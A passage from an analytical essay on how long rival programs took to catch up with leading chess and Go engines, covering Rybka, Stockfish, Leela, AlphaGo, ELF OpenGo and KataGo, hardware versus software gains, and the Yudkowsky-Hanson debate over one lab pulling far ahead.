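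Free programs were further behind. ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* reports a rating list on which the free program Ruffian was 78 points below the leading commercial program, and Crafty, whose source code was public, was 143 points below it. At 50 points a year, Crafty's gap corresponds to about three years. The true lag was probably longer, because the list compared programs on the same machine, while part of the 50 points a year came from faster machines.

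### Rybka's lead and the dispute over copied code

In January 2004 Rybka, a program by Vasik Rajlich, finished 53rd out of 54 in an online tournament. In December 2005 it won the Paderborn computer championship, and in 2006 it took first place on the SSDF rating list, 94 points above the previous year's leader on the same hardware. Jeroen Noomen, quoted in *Rybka's immortal game*, put the new Fritz 10 about 100 points behind Rybka 2.2. Noomen wrote Rybka's opening book, so he had a stake in the comparison, but Rybka also ranked first on the independent lists. Rybka still lost a short match to Zappa in September 2007, by 5.5 to 4.5.

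The largest jump came with Rybka 3 in August 2008. The top SSDF rating rose by 303 points between the ends of 2007 and 2008. But the SSDF had also moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Grace concluded that both the new program and the new hardware mattered, since CCRL and CEGT recorded large jumps at about the same time without changing hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the SSDF jump as four years of progress at once, or about two years if the 120 points are subtracted.

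Public source code then helped rivals catch up with Rybka. In May 2009 anonymous programmers released the source code of IPPOLIT, a strong engine. Rajlich said they had decompiled Rybka, that is, reconstructed its source code from the finished program. Robert Houdart's engine Houdini followed in 2010. He said many of Houdini's search and evaluation techniques came from IPPOLIT, and its way of using several processors came from Stockfish. Rybka came second in the Thoresen engine tournament in 2010 and 2011, and Houdini was the top-rated program when Grace wrote in 2013.

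Rybka had therefore probably lost its lead by 2010 or 2011, about five years after taking it and two or three years after Rybka 3. The lead appears much longer on the SSDF list, where no other program ended a year ranked above Rybka until Komodo did in 2013. Houdini never appears among the list's year-end leaders, presumably because the SSDF was not testing it. Omitting a competitor from a rating list can add two years or more to the measured lag.

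In June 2011 the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) found that Rajlich had plagiarised two earlier engines, Crafty and Fruit, in his engine Rybka. Fruit had been open source through version 2.1, and version 2.2 came second in the 2005 world computer championship. The ICGA's rules required programs to be original work or to declare whose code they contained. It disqualified Rybka from the championships of 2006 to 2010, four of which it had won, and banned Rajlich for life.

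Fourteen chess programmers wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that the first strong version of Rybka derived from Fruit. Rajlich maintained that his source code was entirely original. The computer scientist Søren Riis, a moderator of the Rybka forum, disputed the investigators' methods and impartiality. In 2015 the ethics commission of the world chess federation gave the ICGA a warning over its handling of the case, but the warning does not show that Rybka was original.

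Rybka's disqualification changed the list of champions but not the program's strength. The copying matters more than the titles for measuring catch-up. If Rybka drew on Fruit, and Houdini on an engine decompiled from Rybka, the delays between these engines reflect how long it took to study and improve a rival's program. Building an equally strong engine independently might have taken much longer.

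### Stockfish: a leader anyone could copy

Stockfish began in 2008 as an open-source project. Its licence lets anyone use or sell the code if they publish the source of any version they distribute. Since 2013, volunteers have lent their computers to Fishtest, a public testing system. Anyone can propose a change to the program, and the changed version then plays thousands of games against the current one. The maintainers normally accept a change only if a statistical test indicates that it makes the program stronger or, for changes that simplify the code, that it doesn't make the program weaker.

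Testing on this scale matters because most improvements are tiny. If 60% of games are drawn, it takes around 50,000 games to distinguish a gain of two Elo points from no gain. Hundreds of volunteers can run such tests every day, many more than a programmer with one PC could.

Because Stockfish's code is public, a follower can match the leader almost immediately by copying it. In 2021 ChessBase began selling Fat Fritz 2, which the Stockfish project described as a copy of a recent development version with minor changes. The project responded by promising more frequent releases. Komodo, an independently written, closed commercial engine, traded the lead with Stockfish until 2017, then fell 96 points behind even though its developers could read Stockfish's code.

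It is less clear that openness made the best engines improve faster. Grace noted in 2013 that programmers often credited open source with a burst of progress, but found no such burst in the ratings after the 2008 jump. Later SSDF figures are mixed. On unchanged hardware, the top program gained 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007, 16 from 2008 to 2016 and 62 from 2017 to 2019. The last period is short, and the middle figure is low partly because Rybka 3's big jump came just before that period.

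### How much came from hardware

Before Deep Blue, engine designers disagreed about how strong faster machines could make their programs. Each extra ply of search (one move by one side) gave Ken Thompson's program Belle about 200 rating points, but in a later experiment the gains diminished beyond seven plies. Regan recounts two opposing forecasts from 1990. Hans Berliner's group concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce world-championship play in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team, which later built Deep Blue, projected that searching 14 or 15 plies would give a rating of 3400. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts. It beat the world champion, but Regan estimates that it played about 550 points below Hsu's projection.

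Newer experiments separate hardware from software by pairing programs with machines from another period. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke (2020) slowed Stockfish 8, a version without a neural network, by limiting how many positions it could search. Its rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 at about the speed of a 486 PC from 1994. With modern software, a home computer could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did. The speeds of old machines are estimates, and the test kept memory at a modern size, but such errors are too small to explain the 100- to 1,000-fold gap in computing power.

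hippke (2021) ran the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, playing the 1990s engine Rebel 6 on a modern server against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it about 941 points behind. About 200 times more computing power had raised Rebel's rating from 2415 to about 2689. The hardware therefore accounts for 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish on a new one, or 23%.

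Hardware seems to matter more over a shorter period. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster between 2013 and 2021, which added 189 points to the rating of Stockfish 3, from 2013. That is half of the 379-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which uses a neural network, on the CCRL list. It is only 30% of the 631 points that the Stockfish team measured by playing new versions against old ones, but that method tends to exaggerate gains. Grace also estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the gains in the preceding decades, though the data were very noisy.

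The share of progress due to hardware also depends on which program runs on the faster machine. Rebel gained about 36 points for each doubling of computing power. Stockfish 8 gained about 52 per doubling between the 486 and a 2019 computer, because newer programs make better use of extra speed.

These rates give another rough check on when PCs matched Deep Blue. In 2002 Deep Fritz searched about three million positions a second, so Deep Blue's speed advantage was about six doublings, worth some 220 to 310 points. Five years of software improvement at 38 points a year would have made up about 190 of those points, leaving Deep Fritz slightly behind. This assumes that Deep Blue's software was as efficient as the commercial programs of 1997. Coding Horror's *Chess*, a blog post on the comparison, argues that it was less efficient, because Deep Blue spent much of its speed on bad moves while Deep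 Fritz searched mainly the strongest ones. If so, Deep Fritz may already have matched Deep Blue by 2002.

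## Go after AlphaGo, 2015 to today

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 in London. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, when it published the program's design. Over the next two years it reported on five more versions.

| Version | First public result | Rating | Main result |
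|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 | 4858 | Beat professionals 60–0 online, and Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | October 2017 | about 4350 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | October 2017 | 5185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
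| AlphaZero | December 2017 | about 4430–4500 | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

The scale extends the ratings of human professionals, and Uberdude put Lee Sedol at about 3600 on it. Some entries are less precise than they look. For example, the rating of the three-day AlphaGo Zero comes from a graph, which Uberdude read as 4350 and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* read as around 4500.

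The Lee Sedol match is also only a rough measure of AlphaGo's strength. A 4–1 score implies a lead of 240 Elo points, but with five games the 95% range runs from about 160 points below Lee to more than 900 above him. Master's 60 straight wins are firmer evidence and put it at least 480 points above its opponents. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, accordingly dates superhuman play to 2017 rather than 2016.

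DeepMind published two recipes that others could follow. The 2016 AlphaGo had one neural network that suggested moves and another that estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained it partly on human games. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules and a single network:

1. The network plays games against itself, with a search improving on its first choice at every move.
2. DeepMind's software trains the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game.
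3. The improved network plays the next games, so the search starts from better suggestions.

DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained networks, so a rival had to write its own software and then pay for the computing to run millions of games of self-play.

### How much of the first lead was hardware

The day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* compared the hardware used by competing Go programs. DeepMind had tested the same AlphaGo design on many set-ups. The smallest, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor (GPU), was rated around 2200, and the largest, with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, was rated well over 3000. Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading older programs, ran on much smaller machines, and Brundage could find no rival cluster with more than about 36 processors. He concluded that AlphaGo on one GPU was only slightly stronger than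 either program, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen.

On DeepMind's chart, Crazy Stone is rated about 1900, some 1,240 points below AlphaGo Fan. Moving AlphaGo from one GPU to a large cluster accounts for about 940 of those points, or roughly three-quarters. The other 300 come from better software and from using even one GPU. A 300-point lead still means an expected score of 85%, so "slightly" describes the gap in Brundage's comparison with the latest Zen better than it describes the gap with Crazy Stone.

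Hardware alone would not have been enough to build AlphaGo, because AlphaGo's design was what made a large cluster useful. Crazy Stone didn't use GPUs, so 280 of them would not have helped it. Facebook's Go program darkfmcts3 used up to 64 GPUs, more than the eight in the single-machine AlphaGo that DeepMind presented as far ahead of earlier programs. Yet darkfmcts3 had reached only a solid 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, on the online server KGS. Brundage wanted to see darkfmcts3 play AlphaGo on equivalent hardware, but Facebook had taken it offline.

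DeepMind also put more people on the problem. Brundage counted 15 to 20 on the AlphaGo team, against one or two on Facebook's program.

The next lead came from training rather than from more hardware during play. Master ran on one machine with four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks, and was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. By then, training used much more hardware than play did. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs for self-play, and DeepMind never disclosed the full cost of training AlphaGo Zero.

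### The rest of the field

The Computer Go Server (CGOS) lets programs play each other automatically and rates them on a scale where GNU Go, an old free program, has 1800 points. Yamashita (2020) plotted the server's highest rating over time in *CGOS max rating graph*. After programmers adopted random sampling of continuations in 2006, the best rating on the full board rose slowly until 2012, then jumped in 2016 with deep learning. Yamashita saw much less improvement on the small 9×9 board.

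The server never rated AlphaGo, so the jump on that graph comes from the programs that were catching up with it. It is hard to say how sudden the jump was, because the server was down from 2012 to 2015 and any gradual progress in those years shows up all at once in 2016. The time limit also fell from 20 to 15 minutes over that break, which would, if anything, have made the later programs play worse.

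Ranks on KGS, where programs also play humans, fill part of the gap. Zen reached 5 dan there in 2011. An experimental version briefly reached the 7 dan range in January 2016, reportedly because its developer had added neural networks. Another program, darkfmcts3, had gained two or three ranks within a few months. So progress had slowed and then sped up again shortly before DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui. Some of the 2016 jump would probably have happened without AlphaGo.

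### The followers

#### Zen and DeepZenGo

Zen, a commercial program by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima, had been winning computer tournaments since 2009. On 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the day, Zen beat the professional Kobayashi Koichi with a head start of three stones. Its successor, DeepZenGo, used deep neural networks like AlphaGo and became AlphaGo's best-known rival. In November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee, DeepZenGo played the 60-year-old former champion Cho Chikun without a handicap and lost the match 2–1.

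#### Fine Art

The Chinese internet company Tencent started work on Fine Art in 2016. In March 2017 the program won the UEC Cup, a computer tournament in Tokyo, ahead of DeepZenGo. In January 2018 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, after giving him a two-stone head start. This is strong evidence that Fine Art was by then stronger than AlphaGo Lee, although one game is not enough to tell by how much.

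*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) lists Fine Art and DeepZenGo among the proprietary implementations of DeepMind's later approach. Because both were closed, outsiders can't work out their training cost, though they can for the open programs. Tencent also produced PhoenixGo, a separate program based on AlphaGo Zero, and released a trained network for it (*Learning to Play*, 2026, a textbook on game-playing programs).

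#### Leela Zero

DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero paper on 18 October 2017. One week later the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source program based on it. He had already written a conventional Go program, Leela, but Leela Zero started with only the rules of the game.

Writing the code was quick, but training the network took far longer. Pascutto asked volunteers to lend their computers for self-play, and by December 2018 they had generated about 11 million games, compared with the 29 million DeepMind used for its strongest AlphaGo Zero. Bugs also slowed the first 10–15% of the run.

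Early on, Leela Zero played a series of games against the Korean professional Haylee. It beat her easily in even games and again when she had two extra stones, but she won easily with three. Uberdude thought she was a little weaker than Fan Hui, so these games don't show how Leela Zero compared with the best professionals.

#### ELF OpenGo

ELF OpenGo, Facebook's second attempt at Go, reimplemented AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. In the spring of 2018, a prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, playing five against each. The program had 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 simulated continuations. The professionals had a financial incentive to win and no time limit, and one game lasted over six hours.

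The prototype's estimate of its own chances sometimes dropped sharply in the middle of a game, for instance because it had misread a ladder, a long forced sequence in which one side chases the other's stones across the board. The professionals gained an advantage from such mistakes but could not hold it to the end.

Facebook also played the ELF prototype against Leela Zero's April 2018 network, giving both the same time per move. ELF won 980 games and lost 18, a lead of about 700 Elo points. The match is one of the few clear head-to-head measurements in this race, and it shows how far a company with a large computing cluster had got ahead of Leela Zero's volunteers within six months.

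The team then trained a new version from scratch on 2,000 GPUs for 16 days, producing about 20 million games. The program was superhuman after nine days, and the final network was about 150 points stronger than the prototype. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* puts the computation at 74 GPU-years.

Facebook copied almost all of DeepMind's method, including the network size and the 1,600 simulated continuations per move in self-play. It had to work out the details that DeepMind's papers omitted, such as how strongly the search should favour less explored moves and whether the training data should treat late moves in a game differently from early ones. The team was well equipped and reproduced the result despite these gaps.

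Facebook released its code, trained networks and game records, but Facebook AI (2019) acknowledged that most researchers would lack the computing power to repeat the run.

#### KataGo

KataGo, which David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street introduced in February 2019, reached ELF's level with much less computing power. Wu's main training run used at most 28 GPUs for 19 days, or about 1.4 GPU-years. He kept AlphaGo Zero's basic loop of search and self-play but changed what the network learned from each game.

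One change was to vary the amount of search. KataGo searches thoroughly on about a quarter of the moves and learns good play only from those. It searches quickly on the rest, so it finishes more games and gets more evidence about which positions lead to a win. Another change was to have the network predict who would own each point of the board at the end. Comparing this prediction with the final board shows which areas the network predicted wrongly, which the result of the game alone doesn't show.

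KataGo played three 400-game matches against ELF's final network on the same GPU. When each side searched 1,600 continuations per move, KataGo won 239 games, a lead of 69 Elo points. It won 246 and 254 games in the two timed matches. Each lead has a 95% margin of error of about ±36 points, so KataGo was clearly stronger than ELF, but not by much. Most of the evidence for KataGo's strength against professionals comes from this comparison, because ELF had played professionals and KataGo hadn't.

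Volunteers later helped train KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimated that by 2022 KataGo had played some 57 million games and used at least 15,881 GPU-days. It needed only about 3% of that GPU time to pass ELF. Most of the training took it to levels that no open program had reached before.

### How long the followers took

No follower played any version of AlphaGo, so none of these lags is based on a head-to-head match. The dates below are when each side made its result public. DeepMind's systems reached their levels somewhat earlier than those dates, so the true lags are a little longer if the followers announced their results faster than DeepMind did.

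| DeepMind's level | Follower | Lag | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | Fine Art, January 2018 | 22 months at most | Indirect, through a handicap game with Ke Jie |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | ELF OpenGo, spring 2018 | about 25 months | Indirect, through even games with professionals |
| AlphaGo Master (December 2016) | KataGo, around 2020 | 3 to 4 years | Guess |
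| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (October 2017) | KataGo, around 2021 | 3 to 4 years | Guess |

The figures for AlphaGo Lee are fairly reliable. ELF's 20–0 record implies, at 95% confidence, a lead of at least about 280 points over the professionals it played, while AlphaGo Lee was rated only about 140 points above Lee Sedol. ELF's opponents were on average somewhat weaker than the world's best, but probably not by enough to put ELF below AlphaGo Lee. Fine Art's lag is a maximum because the program may have reached that level well before January 2018.

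Games against professionals are no use for measuring how long rivals took to catch up with Master. If Master's rating of 4858 is right, it would lose to a top human about once in 1,400 games. A program several hundred points weaker would also win nearly every game, so ELF's perfect record against professionals can't show whether it was as strong as Master.

The dates for Master and AlphaGo Zero therefore depend on a chain of comparisons. Tian and colleagues called ELF's new network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size, including the three-day AlphaGo Zero, which would put ELF's rating at about 4350 to 4500. The KataGo version in the original paper was about 70 to 100 points stronger than ELF. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found the 2022 KataGo to be about 939 points stronger than that version, even when it searched a third as many positions. Together,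 these figures put the 2022 network at around 5400 or more, above AlphaGo Zero's 5185. If KataGo gained strength at a steady rate between 2019 and 2022, it passed Master around 2020 and AlphaGo Zero around 2021.

Each of these comparisons could be wrong. ELF's developers made the first one themselves, without a match. Much of the 939-point gain comes from games among KataGo networks, and such games tend to exaggerate progress. The 2022 paper says only that recent versions of KataGo are probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero.

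The same paper gives another example of how badly such chains can go wrong. It estimates the strength of a copy of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions per move and had never played a human. A chain through GNU Go gives a rating of 3174, about that of the 300th best human player. Chains through Pachi, another open-source program, give 3419 or 3813, depending on how much Pachi searched. A fourth chain, through earlier versions of AlphaGo, places the program slightly above Lee Sedol. The first three estimates differ by up to 639 points, almost twice the gap between Master and AlphaGo Zero. An error of that size could change the lags in the last two rows by a year or more.

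The three-day AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, was weaker than Master, which had appeared ten months earlier. DeepMind had therefore first shown that level of play with Master, and the lag to ELF's final network in February 2019 is about 26 months. Counting from AlphaGo Zero's publication gives 16 months, which measures how long a rival took to reproduce a published method.

By that measure the followers were fast, with ELF's prototype beating top professionals about six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. DeepMind stopped competing with AlphaGo after the Ke Jie match and published no stronger Go program after 2017, so the followers only had to reach a fixed target. We don't know how KataGo would do against a program that DeepMind had kept improving.

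### Was one laboratory far ahead?

Three days after DeepMind's announcement, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero to reopen a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. They had argued about whether one AI project could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected progress to come from many firms that built specialised parts and traded them, so that no single project would get far ahead.

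In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the new program fitted his view much better. It had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger as a result. It was simpler in design than earlier versions and didn't depend on components from a wide market. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

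He offered two explanations, which might both be true, for why others might be unable to build their own AlphaGo Zero. One was that Google had TPUs, which weren't generally available. The other was that DeepMind had a "silo of expertise", meaning that its staff knew how to make published ideas work when others did not.

Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed for general intelligence. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of many tools, and that in such systems the details matter more than the overall design.

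Later results suggest that neither of Yudkowsky's explanations described a lasting barrier. ELF reached superhuman strength on 2,000 commercially available GPUs, so TPUs were not necessary. But few organisations could afford that many GPUs, so for a while a very large computing budget was still necessary, which is close to what he had in mind. KataGo removed most of that need within about two years. The expertise spread even faster. Pascutto had working code four days after Yudkowsky's post, and by early 2019 Tian and colleagues listed four other open-source reimplementations and five proprietary ones.

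Yudkowsky wrote about what would explain the lead "to the extent that" others could not copy the program, but he didn't predict that nobody would catch up. His description of the lead was fairly accurate. DeepMind was ahead of every known rival from early 2016 until at least 2018, possibly by more than 1,000 points in 2017. The followers caught up largely by using its papers, so their speed is weak evidence of how long the lead would have lasted if DeepMind had kept its methods secret.

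The evidence mostly favours Yudkowsky on the value of human knowledge. All the strong open programs learned without human games. Wu found that a few hand-made inputs, such as whether a ladder would work, still helped. In short test runs without those inputs and some minor Go-specific shortcuts, KataGo reached the same strength but needed about 1.55 times as much training.

Hanson's picture of a market in components seems to fit Go better after 2017 than before. Leela Zero trained partly on data from ELF's networks. KataGo borrowed a search setting from SAI, the academic project that found cycles among its networks, and followed Leela Zero in starting with a small network and enlarging it. It adapted its prediction of board ownership from an earlier program, CGI, and its prediction of the opponent's reply from Facebook's first Go program. KataGo, the strongest open program, grew out of a community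 that exchanged parts freely. But the central part came from one laboratory, and the exchange began only after that laboratory published it.

Results in Go can't settle the larger dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and Hanson's main claim was about systems that must do many different things. Go has fixed rules, complete information and unlimited practice, which makes it close to the best case for a single simple method.

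### The strongest programs in 2026

KataGo is probably the strongest Go program that anyone can download in 2026, but the evidence is a few years old. In 2022 its developers were testing larger networks that might be up to 150 points stronger than the version described above. *Learning to Play* still lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and PhoenixGo among the available self-learning programs, although Leela Zero has had no release since April 2019.

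*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that bots held most of the top places on the KGS Go server, and that several of them were versions of KataGo. The researchers' own bot, which used a newer type of neural network, ranked ninth, ahead of some KataGo bots and behind others. Outsiders did not know how much computing power each bot used, so the ranking is weak evidence of which program was best. The researchers' bot had an estimated rating of 3848, about the level of a top professional. It won two of three games against strong professionals and lost the third largely because of a weakness that early versions of KataGo also had.

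Two closed Chinese programs, Fine Art and Golaxy, may be at least as strong as KataGo, but outsiders cannot run them on equal hardware to find out.

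## Chess after AlphaZero, and a crowd forecast that came due

In December 2017, less than two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 at chess, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That score put AlphaZero about 100 Elo points ahead, give or take 35 at 95% confidence. Silver and colleagues report that 25 of the wins came in its 50 games as White and only 3 in its 50 games as Black.

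### The dispute over the match

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the result "not particularly meaningful" because of the match conditions, in comments that Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't use the code that decides when a position deserves extra time. DeepMind also ran a year-old version of Stockfish, with more search threads than anyone had properly tested and far too little memory for storing the positions it had already analysed. Romstad expected a much higher percentage of draws under more normal conditions.

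The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quotes a researcher, Collados, who also found the time limit odd, since nearly all competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected instead to the hardware, because he thought AlphaZero was running on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like his own laptop. He was wrong about the match, where AlphaZero had only four TPUs, but his description fits the training, which used thousands.

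DeepMind replied a year later in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), which reported a 1,000-game match. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018), DeepMind had played the match in early 2018 with a newly trained AlphaZero.

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time limit | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
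| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Implied lead in Elo points | 100 ± 35 | 52 ± 8 |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's lead fell by about half. But AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger program, winning about 26 games for every loss. Because DeepMind changed several conditions at once and retrained AlphaZero, we can't tell from the two matches which objection mattered most.

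DeepMind also tried to answer other criticisms. AlphaZero won matches against the newest development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book, a library of prepared first moves. The book helped, and Stockfish won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues attribute some of these losses to randomness they added to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid repeated games. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as much time as AlphaZero.

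Romstad had complained that ordinary users couldn't buy AlphaZero's hardware. This turned out to matter little for playing, because DeepMind's researchers judged one of their TPUs to be about as fast as an Nvidia Titan V, a graphics card on general sale. It mattered more for training. DeepMind released 210 games from the matches but not the program, so outsiders couldn't repeat the matches under their own conditions.

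### Leela Chess Zero

In the same comments, Romstad predicted that hobbyists and average-sized companies would not be able to afford to train such a program, but he thought volunteers with a large network of computers might manage it. In January 2018 Gary Linscott, a Stockfish co-author who had built its testing system, Fishtest, announced such a project, Leela Chess Zero, which adapted the Go program Leela Zero to chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, each volunteer's computer downloads the latest neural network, plays games with it and uploads them to a server, which regularly sends out a new network trained on everyone's games.

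As in Go, DeepMind's paper left out information that followers needed. In Albert Silver's interview *Leela Chess Zero* (2018), Linscott said that chess required a critical change to the part of the network that proposes moves, and that the paper didn't mention it. Bugs also delayed the project. By late April, the project had played 8.2 million training games, compared with the 44 million that Linscott remembered DeepMind using, and its network was much smaller than AlphaZero's.

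Albert Silver tested Leela that month on a laptop with a fast graphics card. Leela scored 15.5 out of 20 against an engine rated 2494 and 14.5 out of 29 against one rated just over 2700, so he estimated its strength at around 2700. Linscott gave a range of 2600 to 2800, compared with about 3300 for Stockfish. A few days earlier, Lystad had estimated 2500 in *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero*.

Leela's play was also uneven. It solved 41 of 100 easy tactical puzzles, while Firefly, an engine rated 2250, solved 94. A benchmark of such puzzles would have wrongly ranked Firefly above Leela, which won all ten games they played before Albert Silver stopped the match.

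Leela's progress is easiest to follow in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online competition with several seasons a year. Engines compete in a ladder of divisions, and the top two in the highest division play a 100-game final called the Superfinal. In April 2018, Leela finished near the bottom of the field, as Metaculus noted a few months later. It also lost a side match to the engine Scorpio, with 4 wins, 3 draws and 13 losses.

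| TCEC season | Date of result | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | April 2018 | Near the bottom |
| 13 | August 2018 | Won the fourth division, third in the third division |
| 14 | February 2019 | Lost the final to Stockfish, 49.5–50.5 |
| 15 | May 2019 | Beat Stockfish in the final, 53.5–46.5 |
| 16 | September 2019 | Third in the top division, missed the final |
| 17 | April 2020 | Beat Stockfish in the final, 52.5–47.5 |
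| 18 | July 2020 | Lost the final to Stockfish, 46.5–53.5 |

If the April 2018 estimates are roughly right, Leela was about 600 points behind Stockfish at the time and closed nearly all of that gap in less than ten months. The figure is rough because Linscott's estimates depended heavily on hardware and time limits, and TCEC's conditions differed from those on Albert Silver's laptop.

Leela's first title is weaker evidence that it was the better engine than it may seem. Leela won 14 games in that final and lost 7, with 79 draws. If two equally strong engines play 21 decisive games, the chance that a particular one wins at least 14 is about 9%. Over its four finals against Stockfish from 2019 to July 2020, Leela scored 202 points out of 400. It also won a 200-game match in another event, which Chess.com reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*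 (2020). So the two engines were about equal in this period on the hardware the organisers chose. The choice of hardware mattered because Leela is built for graphics processors and Stockfish for ordinary ones.

### A small neural network in Stockfish

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand and volunteers tuned through Fishtest. Its strength came from applying that formula to tens of millions of positions per second. A network as large as AlphaZero's would have made it much slower.

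The solution came from shogi programmers, who had developed a small network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network is fast enough because a typical move changes only a few squares, so most of the numbers inside it stay the same and the engine recalculates only the rest. The network runs on an ordinary processor and replaces the handwritten formula, but the engine keeps its usual search.

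NNUE also learned differently from Leela, which trained on the results of games that began with random moves. NNUE's developers had an existing engine search millions of positions to a moderate depth, then trained the network to predict the engine's evaluations.

Stockfish's developers added NNUE to the main program on 6 August 2020. It gained 93 Elo points over the old evaluation in 60,000 fast games on a single thread, and 89 in 40,000 games on eight threads, each with an error of about two points. A few days earlier, a forum thread titled *SPCC* had included a similar result from a tester outside the project, in which a development build scored about 112 points above Stockfish 11 over 1,000 games. One poster thought that ordinary development would have taken about three years to gain as much.

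Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the release that followed, Stockfish 12, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11. Part of that gain came from changes other than the network. For a while the engine used both evaluations, with the network handling the more balanced positions. According to *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess that draws on Stockfish's documentation, the developers removed the old formula in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker.

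The gain was much harder to see against Leela. Stockfish had already regained the TCEC title in July 2020, before the merge, with 53.5 points out of 100. In the next final, in October, it scored 54.5. Its implied lead over Leela rose by 7 Elo points, from 24 to 31, although its own tests had shown a gain of about 90. With only 100 games in each match, the 7-point rise could be off by about 55 points either way, but even the top of that range is well short of 90. Leela's developers had also improved their program in the meantime. The rest of the shortfall probably reflects the tests, which matched Stockfish against itself at fast time limits, where draws were less common than in a TCEC final.

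The two projects then began to cooperate. Stockfish's 2021 announcement of version 14 lists a collaboration with the Leela team as one of the two main reasons its network had improved. Leela, which had briefly taken the lead, thus helped Stockfish regain it. The collaboration was easy to arrange because both projects were open source.

Stockfish still leads in 2026. It won its twelfth TCEC title in a row by beating a newcomer, Reckless, 59 to 41 in the final that ended in April, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports. A later release, Stockfish 19, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18 in the project's own tests. Leela lost the previous six finals to Stockfish but scored between 41.5 and 48, better than Reckless did, as Blass (2026) showed in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*. Another poster in that thread noted that Leela scored 50% against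 Stockfish in the division stage of the same season, though over only a few games.

These scores are hard to compare with those from the 2019 finals, because decisive games rose from 21 in the May 2019 final to 64 in April 2026. TCEC starts games from set openings, many of which favour one side, and more lopsided openings produce fewer draws. The same difference in strength can therefore produce a larger or smaller gap in score, depending on the openings.

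Romstad also predicted in 2017 that the era of hundreds of distinctive chess engines was over. This looks too pessimistic. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that Reckless displaced Leela from the final, in a season when another strong engine, Torch, made its first appearance. The spread of networks that run on ordinary processors presumably helped small teams stay competitive.

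### What the Metaculus question asked

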